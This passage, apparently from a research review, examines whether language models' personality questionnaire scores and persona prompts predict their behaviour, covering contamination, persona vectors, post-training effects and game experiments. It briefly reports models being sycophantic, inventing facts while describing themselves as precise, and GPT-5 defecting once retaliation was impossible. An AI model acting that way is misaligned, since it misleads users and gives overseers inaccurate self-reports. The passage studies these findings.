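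A model's answers may change with the language of a questionnaire because the model has learned that average scores differ between countries, so the change isn't clear evidence for item-mapping. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) collected 8,000 simulated responses to a ten-item Big Five inventory, varying whether the model played an American or a South Korean and whether the inventory was in English or Korean. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries on all five traits, though its scores were too high on average and varied too little. A question in Korean may therefore lead a model to answer more like a Korean respondent, even if the prompt doesn't mention a nationality.

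Language also affects how models write outside questionnaires. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) reports on a study in which Claude used more polite phrasing and showed "greater warmth" in Arabic. If both self-report and ordinary writing change with language, the change in self-report may reflect a change in how the model behaves. To find out, researchers would have to measure both in the same models and check whether they shift in the same direction.

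### Replacing the memorised items

The obvious remedy for contamination is to write new questions. Lee and colleagues did this with TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They started from the 71 items of the BFI and SD-3, which GPT-4 expanded into 1,600 more specific descriptions. GPT-4 then combined each description with five situations from a large database of everyday knowledge and wrote a four-option question for each combination. Two options suit a person high in the trait, and the other two suit a person low in it.

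For example, the item "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a question from someone who walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. One option is to start walking alone, and another is to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class.

A model can't answer a TRAIT question by recalling a BFI item and its score. If models knew only how questionnaire items map to traits, telling a model to be high or low in a trait should reliably change its BFI score and have little effect on TRAIT. Lee and colleagues found instead that persona prompts moved Big Five scores in the intended direction in 77.5% of cases on TRAIT and only 45.0% on the BFI. This resembles the gap that Borman and colleagues found between simulation and survey, and it has a similar weakness. The models refused to answer 30.8% of BFI items, even in multiple-choice form, and none of the TRAIT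 questions, so the prompts may have worked less often on the BFI for reasons unrelated to what the models knew.

The team also reworded the questions and counted how often the answers changed, though not to test memorisation. If models answer the BFI by recalling its exact wording, rewording should change their answers more often on the BFI than on newly written questions. The answers changed for 22.9% of BFI items and 24.5% of the newly written Big Five questions in TRAIT. The exact wording of the BFI therefore seems to have had no special importance, at least in these mostly small models.

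A model could still do well on TRAIT with a shallower kind of knowledge. Two psychologists looked at a sample of 200 items and could tell with 97.5% accuracy whether an option indicated a high or low level of the trait. This shows that the questions are well made, but also that the intended answer is obvious. A model told to be extraverted can pick the option with a friend in it just by knowing that "extraverted" means sociable, without knowing how extraverts behave when the connection is less direct. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, so a model may do well only because it shares GPT-4's stereotypes.

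The answers also don't directly measure behaviour. In the walking example, the model recommends what somebody else should do. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025) criticises TRAIT and similar tests for failing to capture how personality appears in real situations, and for assuming that a trait looks the same in every culture.

Lee and colleagues found that answers often varied across the five situations written for the same description, and took this as a sign that a model's personality depends on the situation, as a person's does. For agreeableness, 51.9% of the sets of five split three to two. But if every answer were decided by a coin toss, 62.5% of sets would be expected to split this way, so the variation could be largely noise.

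TRAIT's advantage may not last, because the team planned to publish its questions. Models later trained on them could have memorised them too.

### Why contamination is not evidence against learned associations

Contamination makes a good inventory score less informative. At worst, a model that had only memorised the inventory would score just as well, so the score, like the 5 on the worry item, is no evidence for one explanation over another.

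But contamination doesn't make learned associations less likely. A psychology student who has memorized the BFI may also know a lot about anxious people. Contamination would count against the association explanation only if models that memorized more of the inventories learned less about how people behave. The opposite is more plausible, because larger models trained on more text have more opportunity to learn both.

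Removing every inventory from a model's training data would therefore be a limited test. The model could still learn how traits and behaviour go together from the many stories, diaries and arguments involving anxious, sociable or careless people.

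## What can a model learn about traits and behaviour from text, and at what stage of training?

A character introduced as anxious in a novel will usually do something anxious later. Biographies and the case histories in psychology textbooks also often describe a person before recounting what they did. A model that predicts such text word by word will predict the actions better if it uses the earlier description.

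An invented example shows how much better. Suppose half the investors in a collection of stories are anxious and half are calm. When the market falls, 70% of the anxious ones sell and 30% of the calm ones do. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that ignored temperament could do no better than give "sold" a probability of ½, for a penalty of 1 bit per story. A model that took temperament into account would have an average penalty of

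−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

The saving of 0.12 bits is small, but pretraining consists of a vast number of small savings like this one.

The 70% in this example is the share of anxious characters who sell in the stories. It may differ from the share of anxious people who sell in real life, and pretraining includes no check against that real share. If novelists made 95% of their anxious investors sell, a well-trained model would learn 95%.

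### Traits in ordinary adjectives

According to the lexical hypothesis, the idea behind the Big Five, the most important differences between people end up as words in everyday language, often single adjectives such as "shy" or "careless". If so, a model could learn about the five traits without reading a personality questionnaire.

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave models 208 personal stories and asked for one adjective to describe each author. For each story, they recorded the probability of each of 100 trait adjectives. They then applied singular value decomposition, a method related to factor analysis, to find the few patterns that best reproduce the resulting table. Five patterns accounted for 74.3% of the variation, and each corresponded to a different Big Five trait.

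That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the five dimensions were partly built into the stories. GPT-4 had written them while playing characters with different combinations of high and low levels of the five traits.

Another of their results is more informative about behaviour. The researchers who generated the stories told GPT-4 not to name the traits, and removed any stories that contained trait words anyway. A model therefore had to infer a word like "careless" from what the character did or how the character told the story. A simple regression on the adjective probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B correctly classified characters as high or low in a trait 91% of the time, compared with 89% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model did slightly better in all four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The models had evidently connected behaviour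 with trait words before post-training, although the behaviour in the stories was GPT-4's portrayal of people with those traits.

*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) compared the correlations between adjectives in a language model with those in human ratings. Only 3.0% of the correlations that were statistically significant in the human data had the opposite sign in the model.

The Big Five don't always emerge, however. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) grouped 2,818 adjectives by their embeddings alone, and these groups described online communities less well than the Big Five did. In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), a five-factor analysis of simulated people produced introversion, assertiveness, dishonesty, unconventionality and a "provincial" factor, but nothing like neuroticism.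 Models learn a lot about which descriptions go together, but the Big Five are only one way to summarise what they learn.

### Predicting one answer from another

Many adjectives that go together are near-synonyms, so relations between questionnaire items are a harder test. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked several AI systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, how strongly people's answers to pairs of items correlate. All the systems did better than the vast majority of both laypeople and academic experts. But psychologists have published many such correlations, so the models may have memorised some of them.

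In a 2026 study in *iScience*, Rotem Monsa and two colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested GPT-4 on new questionnaire items. GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and another from an astrology textbook, then predicted how people would respond. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that the questionnaires did not exist on the internet, so GPT-4 could not have looked up the answers. The team gave both questionnaires to 600 people. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, the predicted average answers had a correlation of 0.71 with the real ones for the psychiatric items and 0.85 for the astrological ones. For the relations between items, the correlations between predicted and real values were 0.74 and 0.69, respectively.

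GPT-4 predicted the average answers to the astrological items better than those to the psychiatric items, even though the astrological items did not form coherent traits. So predicting averages well is weak evidence of knowledge about traits. It may only require knowing what people are willing to say about themselves. For example, few people are likely to agree that they often suspect others' motives. Predicting how items relate to each other is better evidence, because those relations depend on which answers tend to come from the same person.

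Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, had models play real individuals. For each of 816 people in China, a model received the person's answers to 20 Big Five questions and had to predict their answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as anxiety, resilience and risk perception. The correlations between scales in the models' answers followed the human pattern closely (R² above 0.88), and much better than predictions based on similarity of meaning did. But the models exaggerated these correlations. For Gemini 2.5, the slope relating model correlations to human ones was 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 would become roughly 0.43.

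Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human data. People misread items or answer carelessly, which weakens the correlations between their scores. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂),

where a reliability of 1 means no noise. With reliabilities of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.375, and a model that reproduced this noise-free value would have a slope of 1.25.

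Noise doesn't seem to explain all of the exaggeration. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) ran a similar test with 272 Taiwanese students and 14 Llama and Qwen models. After the correction, the models with at least 7 billion weights still exaggerated the human correlations by 19% to 39%. This would happen if the models had learned from text a stereotype that worriers are nearly always lonely and dissatisfied too.

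All these questionnaire studies concern what people say about themselves. A model could learn that people who report worrying also report feeling lonely, without learning whether they sell their shares when the market falls. Even in people, questionnaire answers predict actions poorly.

### What base models can do

Base models help show when a model acquires this knowledge, because they have not been trained as assistants. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, the base versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model already reproduced the human correlations at full strength or stronger, and instruction tuning exaggerated them further.

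In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the process using copies of the model OLMo-3 that its developers had saved during pretraining. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to act as somebody, the team described a character called Alex, for example as a person who intends to cause harm, put him in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet, and let the model continue the text. This is close to what the association explanation requires, since the text gives Alex's disposition and the model has to supply his action.

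From the continuations, the team calculated a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait:

persona vector = average activations when Alex has the trait − average activations when he has the opposite trait.

Researchers could extract working trait vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from these early copies of the model still steered the finished assistant. The vector for evil reached nearly its full effect early on, while the one for humour barely worked even by the end of pretraining. The vectors also kept changing during training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final version (1 would mean the same direction).

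The study's four traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Keeping the money in a lost wallet is almost part of the meaning of "evil", so these results don't show that a model so early in training would connect neuroticism with bonds.

### How post-training changes the effect of a persona

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what post-training does to persona effects that a base model already has. They used seven pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version of it. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights and came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Tülu families.

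The personas covered 57 attributes, including risk tolerance, empathy, age, occupation and hobbies. Each prompt gave one short statement about the persona, such as "You accept moderate risk", then a situation and two options, A and B. Depending on the question, the model had to give an opinion, judge somebody's behaviour or make a decision, such as whether to join a neighbourhood clean-up or visit an exhibition.

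The team measured how strongly the model leaned towards A. For a question q and a persona P, the log odds are

z(q, P) = log p(A) − log p(B),

which is 0 when the model finds both answers equally likely. The effect of an attribute is the difference in z between two prompts that differ only in that attribute.

Suppose option A is a risky share fund. A base model chooses it with probability 0.6 for a daring persona and 0.4 for a cautious one. The log odds are 0.41 and −0.41, so the effect, which is the difference between them, is about 0.81. After training, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effect is 2.20. The *gain* is the factor by which training multiplied the effect, here 2.20 / 0.81 ≈ 2.7.

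Because this ratio varies between questions, Zhou and colleagues fitted one gain to many questions by least squares. Leaving out the weights that balance different kinds of question, the formula is

g = Σxy / Σx²,

where x is the effect in the base model and y the effect after training. If a second question has an effect of 0.40 before training and 0.60 after it, the gain for the two together is about 2.5. For a new question with a base effect of 0.50, the predicted effect after training is then about 1.2. The team fitted gains on 181 questions and tested the predictions on 45 new ones.

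Most effects kept their direction after training. The base model's effects, multiplied by a single factor for all attributes, predicted 62% to 79% of the total squared size of the trained model's effects on the new questions. The effects' average strength changed much more, from 0.76 times the base model's level in one pair to 4.96 times in another.

The team then allowed a separate gain for every combination of attribute and type of question, 171 in all. This reliably improved the predictions in only two pairs, by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5. Even in OLMo-3, the typical error fell by only about 4%.

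For three models, the team could also separate the effects of two stages of post-training. These were supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. If a stage scaled all persona effects by the same factor, multiplying the earlier effects by a single number (a gain) would remove nearly all the error that comes from assuming no change. The table shows how much of that error remained.

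| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo-3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu | 64% | 22% |

DPO therefore came much closer than supervised fine-tuning to simply rescaling the effects. In OLMo-3, the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts overall, so the size of the changes doesn't fully explain this difference. Supervised fine-tuning of that model strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of question. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude from their own work on OLMo-3 that post-training "only tunes [the persona's] volume". In these results, that fairly describes DPO but not supervised fine-tuning.

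### What carries over to other models and prompts

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the gains from one pair of models would work for another. They tried all 42 combinations of source and target, scaling the source's gains by one factor. In 40 of them, the predictions were worse than with a single gain fitted to the target. Adding a second adjustable number removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit.

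Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem. The team changed the instructions from addressing the model as "you" to asking what "the respondent" would choose. In all six pairs they tested, gains fitted to the new wording predicted better than those fitted to the old wording.

These failures concern the gains, which describe how effects change with training. The persona effects carried over better. One trained model's effects, multiplied by a suitable constant, captured a median of 47% of another's. Within a single trained model, effects measured with the old wording, scaled the same way, captured 70% to 82% of the effects measured with the new wording.

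Adding other information about the persona made a much bigger difference. When the team put a trait statement into a long fictional profile, the statement's effect in base models fell to between 2% and 10% of what it had been alone. The cause may be the other facts in the profile or just the length of the text.

The main result for the association explanation is that persona effects exist in base models and mostly keep their direction through post-training. This suggests that models learn much of the connection between a persona and its choices during pretraining. Item-mapping doesn't easily explain these effects, because most of the attributes have no corresponding personality inventory, and many of the questions are about decisions or other people's conduct.

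But a model can respond consistently to a persona and still be wrong about the people it represents. The team tested accuracy separately, using American opinion surveys and groups defined by religious attendance, marital status, urban or rural residence, and volunteering. They selected 141 clear differences between groups, and the trained models got the direction right for 57% to 70% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Between two halves of the human respondents, the direction matched 95% of the time. The base models scored 54% to 70%, so post-training hadn't caused the problem. These groups aren't personality types, and larger models may do better.

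The forced choice also makes the task easier, as it did in TRAIT, because a model playing a sociable person only has to pick the option that sounds more sociable. The stories about Alex require the model to come up with the action itself, which is harder, but so far they cover only blunt traits such as evil.

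## Do personality scores and persona prompts predict what a model does?

Zhou and colleagues found that one short statement about a persona can shift a model's choices. But Han and colleagues conclude in *The Personality Illusion* that persona prompts change a model's self-reports and have little effect on its behaviour. Part of the conflict comes from mixing two questions. One is whether a model's default scores, obtained without assigning a persona, predict its behaviour. The other is whether assigning a trait changes its behaviour. Default scores could predict little about a model's behaviour even if assigning a trait changes that behaviour a lot.

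Default scores can show whether a shared disposition underlies the Assistant's self-reports and its behaviour, but testing the plain association explanation requires assigned traits.

### What questionnaires predict in people

Judging models requires a human comparison, and the human correlations mentioned earlier are low, rarely above 0.20. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes a more favourable comparison, in which researchers searched 200 everyday behaviours for the ten most closely tied to each trait. The average correlation for those ten ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) to 0.36 for extraversion. Even these figures are probably too high, because the ten strongest correlations out of 200 will include some that are high by chance. People also reported their own behaviour.

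Personality traits predict a person's average behaviour better than they predict what the person does on a given occasion. *How Stable, Really?* summarises studies by the psychologists Fleeson and Gallagher, who repeatedly asked people how they had behaved in the previous half hour. A person's trait level predicted their overall behaviour, but each person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than people differed from each other.

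Suppose a trait has a correlation r with each single act, and the acts have an average correlation ρ with one another. The trait's correlation with the average of n acts is then

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If a questionnaire score correlates 0.20 with a single act (r) and the acts correlate 0.10 with each other (ρ), the score correlates 0.53 with the average of twenty acts. A model could therefore be as consistent as a person even if its questionnaire scores only weakly predicted a single choice.

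### Default scores and five measures of behaviour

Han and colleagues first gave the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals, to six base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The instruction-tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their Big Five scores varied about 40% less. The correlations between their scores were also more like those found in people. For example, self-regulation was lower when neuroticism was higher, but the base models didn't reliably show this relation.

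The prompts here didn't describe anyone, and a base model has no settled character of its own to report on. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, base models reproduced human correlations between questionnaires while playing particular students, so the two findings only seem to contradict each other.

The team then gave twelve instruction-tuned models four tasks, which produced five measures. They used human research to predict how each trait should relate to each measure.

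| Measure | Task | Traits that should raise it | Traits that should lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 cards to turn over; a bad card costs points and ends the game | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Stereotyping | Assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
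| Overconfidence | Answer factual questions and rate confidence in each answer | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness, self-regulation |
| Inconsistency | Rate confidence in the same answers again | Neuroticism | All the others |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer again after a user prefers the opposite | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism, self-regulation | Openness |

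For each model and measure, the team regressed the behaviour on the six self-reported scores and checked whether each coefficient had the sign expected from research on people. That research gives no clear direction for two of the 30 pairs of trait and measure, which leaves 28 checks per model.

About 24% of the associations were statistically significant. If there were no real relations, about 5% would be significant at the usual threshold, so the scores seem to have had some connection with behaviour. But only 52% of the significant associations were in the same direction as in humans, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The direction sometimes depended on the size of the model. Higher agreeableness scores were associated with less sycophancy in the small models and more in the large ones, and both associations were significant.

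Counting all associations, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction in 43% to 50% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3-235B 82%. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. It matched on 23 of the 28 checks, and random guessing would do at least that well about once in 2,200 attempts. The chance that at least one of twelve models would do so by luck is still only about 1 in 180. But as with Borman and colleagues' 18 comparisons, the checks aren't independent, so these odds exaggerate the evidence.

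### Why repeated runs are a poor substitute for people

A human study compares people who differ in neuroticism, whereas Han and colleagues compared 27 runs of each model. The runs differed only in the system prompt (empty, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions"), the temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and chance. A model with a perfectly stable personality would get the same scores and behave the same way every time, leaving no variation to correlate. If its scores varied only by chance, we would not expect runs with slightly more anxious questionnaire answers to also show more cautious play in a card game.

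The regressions also included a separate baseline for each system prompt and temperature, which removed much of the variation that a model's self-reports and behaviour could have shared.

The standard for success was also strict. If the true correlation in a human population were 0.1, a sample of 27 people would show the right sign only about 69% of the time, rising to about 84% if the correlation were 0.2. GPT-4o's 68% is therefore close to what a small sample of people might produce. The results do show that a model's default questionnaire scores shouldn't be used to predict its behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that the Assistant lacks stable dispositions.

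An older study, *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2024), matched questionnaire statements to situations more closely. It paired each of 180 statements with an everyday scenario and two opposite actions, one of which fitted the statement. Across these pairs, GPT-4's ratings of the statements and the actions had a rank correlation of 0.56. The average correlation was 0.22 for five models and 0.78 for 16 people.

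GPT-4 came close to the human range in this study, perhaps because each scenario illustrated one statement. But rating how well an action "applies to you" is another self-report, so the human figure of 0.78 doesn't show that people's questionnaire answers predict their actions that well.

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits. They contrasted the ratings with known failures, such as inventing facts despite claiming to be precise, or being sycophantic despite claiming to be kind. This is a good reason to be cautious about flattering self-descriptions. However, the study doesn't test whether models that claim more precision invent fewer facts, which it would need to do to show that self-ratings predict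 behaviour.

### What the agreeable persona changed

Han and colleagues also tested traits assigned by a prompt. The agreeable persona was a short instruction, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They phrased the instruction in three ways, each with three sets of adjectives, and measured sycophancy. A second persona, "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", was meant to reduce risk-taking in the card game.

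The widely quoted coefficients, about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, come from regressions that used the scores to predict whether the persona was in the prompt. They don't measure how much the persona changed each score. A coefficient of 3.6 means that when agreeableness is one standard deviation higher, the odds that the prompt contained the persona are about 37 times as high (e^3.6). For sycophancy, the largest coefficient multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

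The persona can be identified reliably from the questionnaire scores and barely from sycophancy, but neither coefficient measures how far the persona changed the behaviour. A tiny increase that occurred in every run would also produce a huge coefficient. The sycophancy results ranged from no detectable relation to a highly significant one, depending on how the prompt was phrased. Han and colleagues kept their conclusions in the 2026 version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their summary for lay readers describes the effect on behaviour as "much weaker", which fits the results better than "none".

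The item-mapping explanation predicts a large change in self-report with little change in behaviour. But the association explanation may not predict much change in behaviour on the sycophancy task either. The model has to judge which answer is more ethical, and a compassionate person has no obvious reason to abandon a compassionate answer because somebody disagrees.

The card game has a different problem, because its prompt tells the model to maximise its points. Suppose 28 cards each gain 10 points and four each lose 30. After k good cards, turning another is worthwhile as long as

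(28 − k) × 10 > 4 × 30,

so the best plan is to turn 16 cards (a seventeenth makes no difference on average). A model that follows the instruction has a reason to choose 16 whether its persona is disciplined or reckless. The self-regulation persona had no detectable effect on risk-taking, but the task left it little room to have one.

In later work, Kocielnik and colleagues gave eleven models the questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations. Personas made the self-reports more diverse in half of the 44 combinations of model and task. But in the nine models that had no link between self-report and behaviour, personas didn't create one. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a link without personas, and personas weakened it. This is evidence against a shared disposition behind self-report and behaviour in most of the models, although a persona could still change behaviour in ways not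 reflected in its questionnaire scores.

### Assigned traits in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In other experiments, assigned traits had very large effects on behaviour. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each played 100 ten-round games against each of five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and two retaliated against defection.

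The researchers first measured each model's default BFI scores. In one condition they put these scores in the prompt as the model's own personality, and in another they gave the model only the rules. All three models cooperated more when they had the scores. The published F statistics make it possible to calculate how much of the variation in cooperation this accounts for, leaving aside the effect of the opponent:

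F / (F + 990),

where 990 is the number of residual degrees of freedom. The result is 49% for GPT-4o, 12% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for GPT-5.

This comparison is evidence about both personality scores and persona prompts. If the default scores had described how the models played, repeating them in the prompt should have changed little. GPT-5 scored 4.27 out of 5 on agreeableness, yet without the scores in the prompt it often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. With the scores in the prompt, it cooperated nearly 100% of the time with the three opponents that rewarded cooperation. Its self-report overstated how cooperative it was by default, but became more accurate once the model was given the scores to follow.

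The researchers then set one trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the others at their measured values. When agreeableness was 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. No other trait had as large an effect.

The item-mapping explanation does not easily account for this result, because no BFI item mentions the game. But cooperativeness is part of what "agreeable" means, so the model needs only the word's definition to connect the trait with the choice. The researchers cite the models' adaptation to their opponents as evidence against such simple matching. Yet the most dramatic result shows no adaptation, since the disagreeable personas defected even against a program that always cooperated.

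A trait can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in the prompt. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) used steering vectors to raise or lower Big Five traits in Mistral-Nemo. Raising agreeableness or conscientiousness made the model more cooperative and easier to exploit. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models towards "thinking" or "feeling", two categories from the Myers-Briggs personality test. The training changed both the models' questionnaire answers and their choices. When recommending films, for example, the feeling version of one Llama model asked for more information in 74.8% of its responses, compared with 5.9% for the thinking version. A persona description in the context window therefore can't fully explain the link between traits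 and behaviour, though training may also have taught some of the behaviour directly.

Prompts often describe the behaviour being tested. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 20 personas with short life stories and had each play 15 rounds of a similar game against GPT-4.1 mini. Prosocial and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently. But one prosocial persona "refuses to exploit anyone, even at personal cost", which is close to an instruction on how to play. Claude Opus 4.6 added the Big Five labels to the personas afterwards.

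The study also ran only one game for each combination of persona, model and temperature, 160 in total, and two of the models cooperated in nearly every round whichever persona they had. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) likewise found that rewording a persona can change a game's outcome even when the payoffs stay the same.

Leon and colleagues also summarise two human studies, which linked cooperation to different traits. In one, agreeableness predicted cooperation in a repeated game. In the other, low neuroticism and high openness predicted it, but only when players could win real money. The models' strong response to agreeableness and weak response to other traits is therefore closer to the dictionary meanings of the trait words than to the human evidence as a whole.

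### Assigned traits in a working day

Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, used a task with less obvious choices. They generated 500 daily schedules containing items such as emails, meetings, lunch and exercise. An agent had to complete every item, each time choosing the next from those remaining. Its prompt described one trait, for example "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public."

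GPT-4o agents with conscientious personas moved work earlier in the day, while those with personas low in conscientiousness put personal time and social media first. Extraverted agents moved meetings and calls earlier, and introverted agents preferred reading and time alone. The prompt included no instruction to arrange the day to suit the agent's personality.

Newsham and Prince measured how much the order changed by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original list into the completed one, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. Without a persona, GPT-4o averaged 0.25. The table shows its averages with personas and the difference between high and low in standard deviations, calculated from the published figures.

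| Trait | High | Low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.79 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.89 | 2.5 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| Agreeableness | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| Neuroticism | 0.61 | 0.46 | 1.2 |

Every persona changed the order more than the control did, so comparing a persona with no persona mostly shows the effect of having any description in the prompt. Comparing high and low levels of a trait is more informative about the trait, but this measure ignores the direction of the change. The extravert and introvert personas rearranged their days by about the same amount, so the difference between them is only 0.2 even though they preferred opposite activities.

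In GPT-3.5, the difference for conscientiousness was also about 0.2, compared with 2.5 in GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 rearranged the list heavily even without a persona, so it may have had trouble with the task itself.

These results fit the association explanation better than item-mapping, because an inventory's scoring key doesn't cover when to answer email. As in TRAIT, though, the connection between trait and behaviour is easy to see, because the names "Meeting" and "Work" make it obvious that one activity is social and the other is work.

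### When the same persona enters another story

A model that had learned general associations between traits and behaviour should be able to apply the same trait in different settings. Wang, Lester and Srivastava tested this in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) with three investigation games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. The games had the same stages and four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. Three models played them with ten personas based on learning styles, in 1,890 sessions.

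Personas affected behaviour. In one model, the success rate in the outbreak game ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did, with one small exception for movement. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the ten personas from an agent's behaviour. It was right 31.9% of the time within a story, but when it was trained on one story and tested on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4%, about the same as guessing.

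The personas that stayed recognisable tended to have descriptions that named an action. "Prefers learning through conversation" led to more talking in every game, while a preference for high-level thinking had no consistent effect. When the researchers removed the action words from one of the most consistent personas but kept its psychological meaning, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. This supports the context explanation, since the prompt already described much of the behaviour that carried over.

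Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) added education, decision style and background to personas defined by age and gender, and found that a model's internal representations of different personas became more alike. In one large Qwen model, the average distance between them fell by nearly 60%. Simple personas also predicted responses to marketing with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for detailed profiles written by experts. The strong effects of single traits in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the scheduling task may therefore shrink when the trait is part of a full character description, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' long profiles.

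The association explanation can still account for some of the failure to carry over between stories. Allport argued that one tendency can appear as quite different acts. If so, a careful investigator might read more manuals when fixing a computer and run more tests when solving a theft. The classifier looked for the same pattern of actions in every story, so it would have missed a persona that was careful in different ways.

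## Could the prompt or the form of the task explain the results?

Wang and colleagues' personas carried over to a new story mainly when their descriptions already named an action. Borman and colleagues' descriptions named no investing behaviour, but the context or form of the task could still explain why their personas did better in the simulation than in the survey.

### How a model gets from a prompt to an action

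Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe in-context learning, the way a model adjusts to the text in its context window, as Bayesian inference over concepts that it acquired in pretraining. Applied to personas, with a character as the concept, the idea is

P(action | prompt) = Σ P(action | character) × P(character | prompt),

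where the sum runs over all the characters the model could be playing.

Suppose a model represents two kinds of investor: timid ones, who choose the bond 80% of the time, and ordinary ones, who choose it 50% of the time. Without any description, the model assigns a 10% chance that the investor is timid, so it chooses the bond with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. Suppose the prompt then says that the investor dreads losing money, a description ten times as likely to be written about a timid investor as about an ordinary one. The odds that the investor is timid rise from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%, and the probability of choosing the bond rises to about 0.66.

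The prompt changed only the model's estimate of who the investor is, while the 80% and the 50% came from training. With a description this explicit, the model needs only an ordinary understanding of language to connect the persona with the bond. With the bare label "Neuroticism: High", it also needs some knowledge of neurotic people.

The theory treats steering as a change in the model's initial belief about a character, and examples as evidence about that character. Bigelow and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. The model saw up to 128 statements, each with the character's "yes" or "no" answer, and then had to answer a new one. As the number of examples grew, its answers changed slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelled off. Steering vectors moved the point where the rapid change began. The theory's predictions correlated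 at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data.

Because the change is rapid, a little extra text can have a large effect when the model is near the tipping point. Two prompts with nearly the same information could therefore produce very different persona effects. But the model in this experiment only accepted or rejected statements about itself, so the results are about self-report.

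### Did the simulation prompt contain more information?

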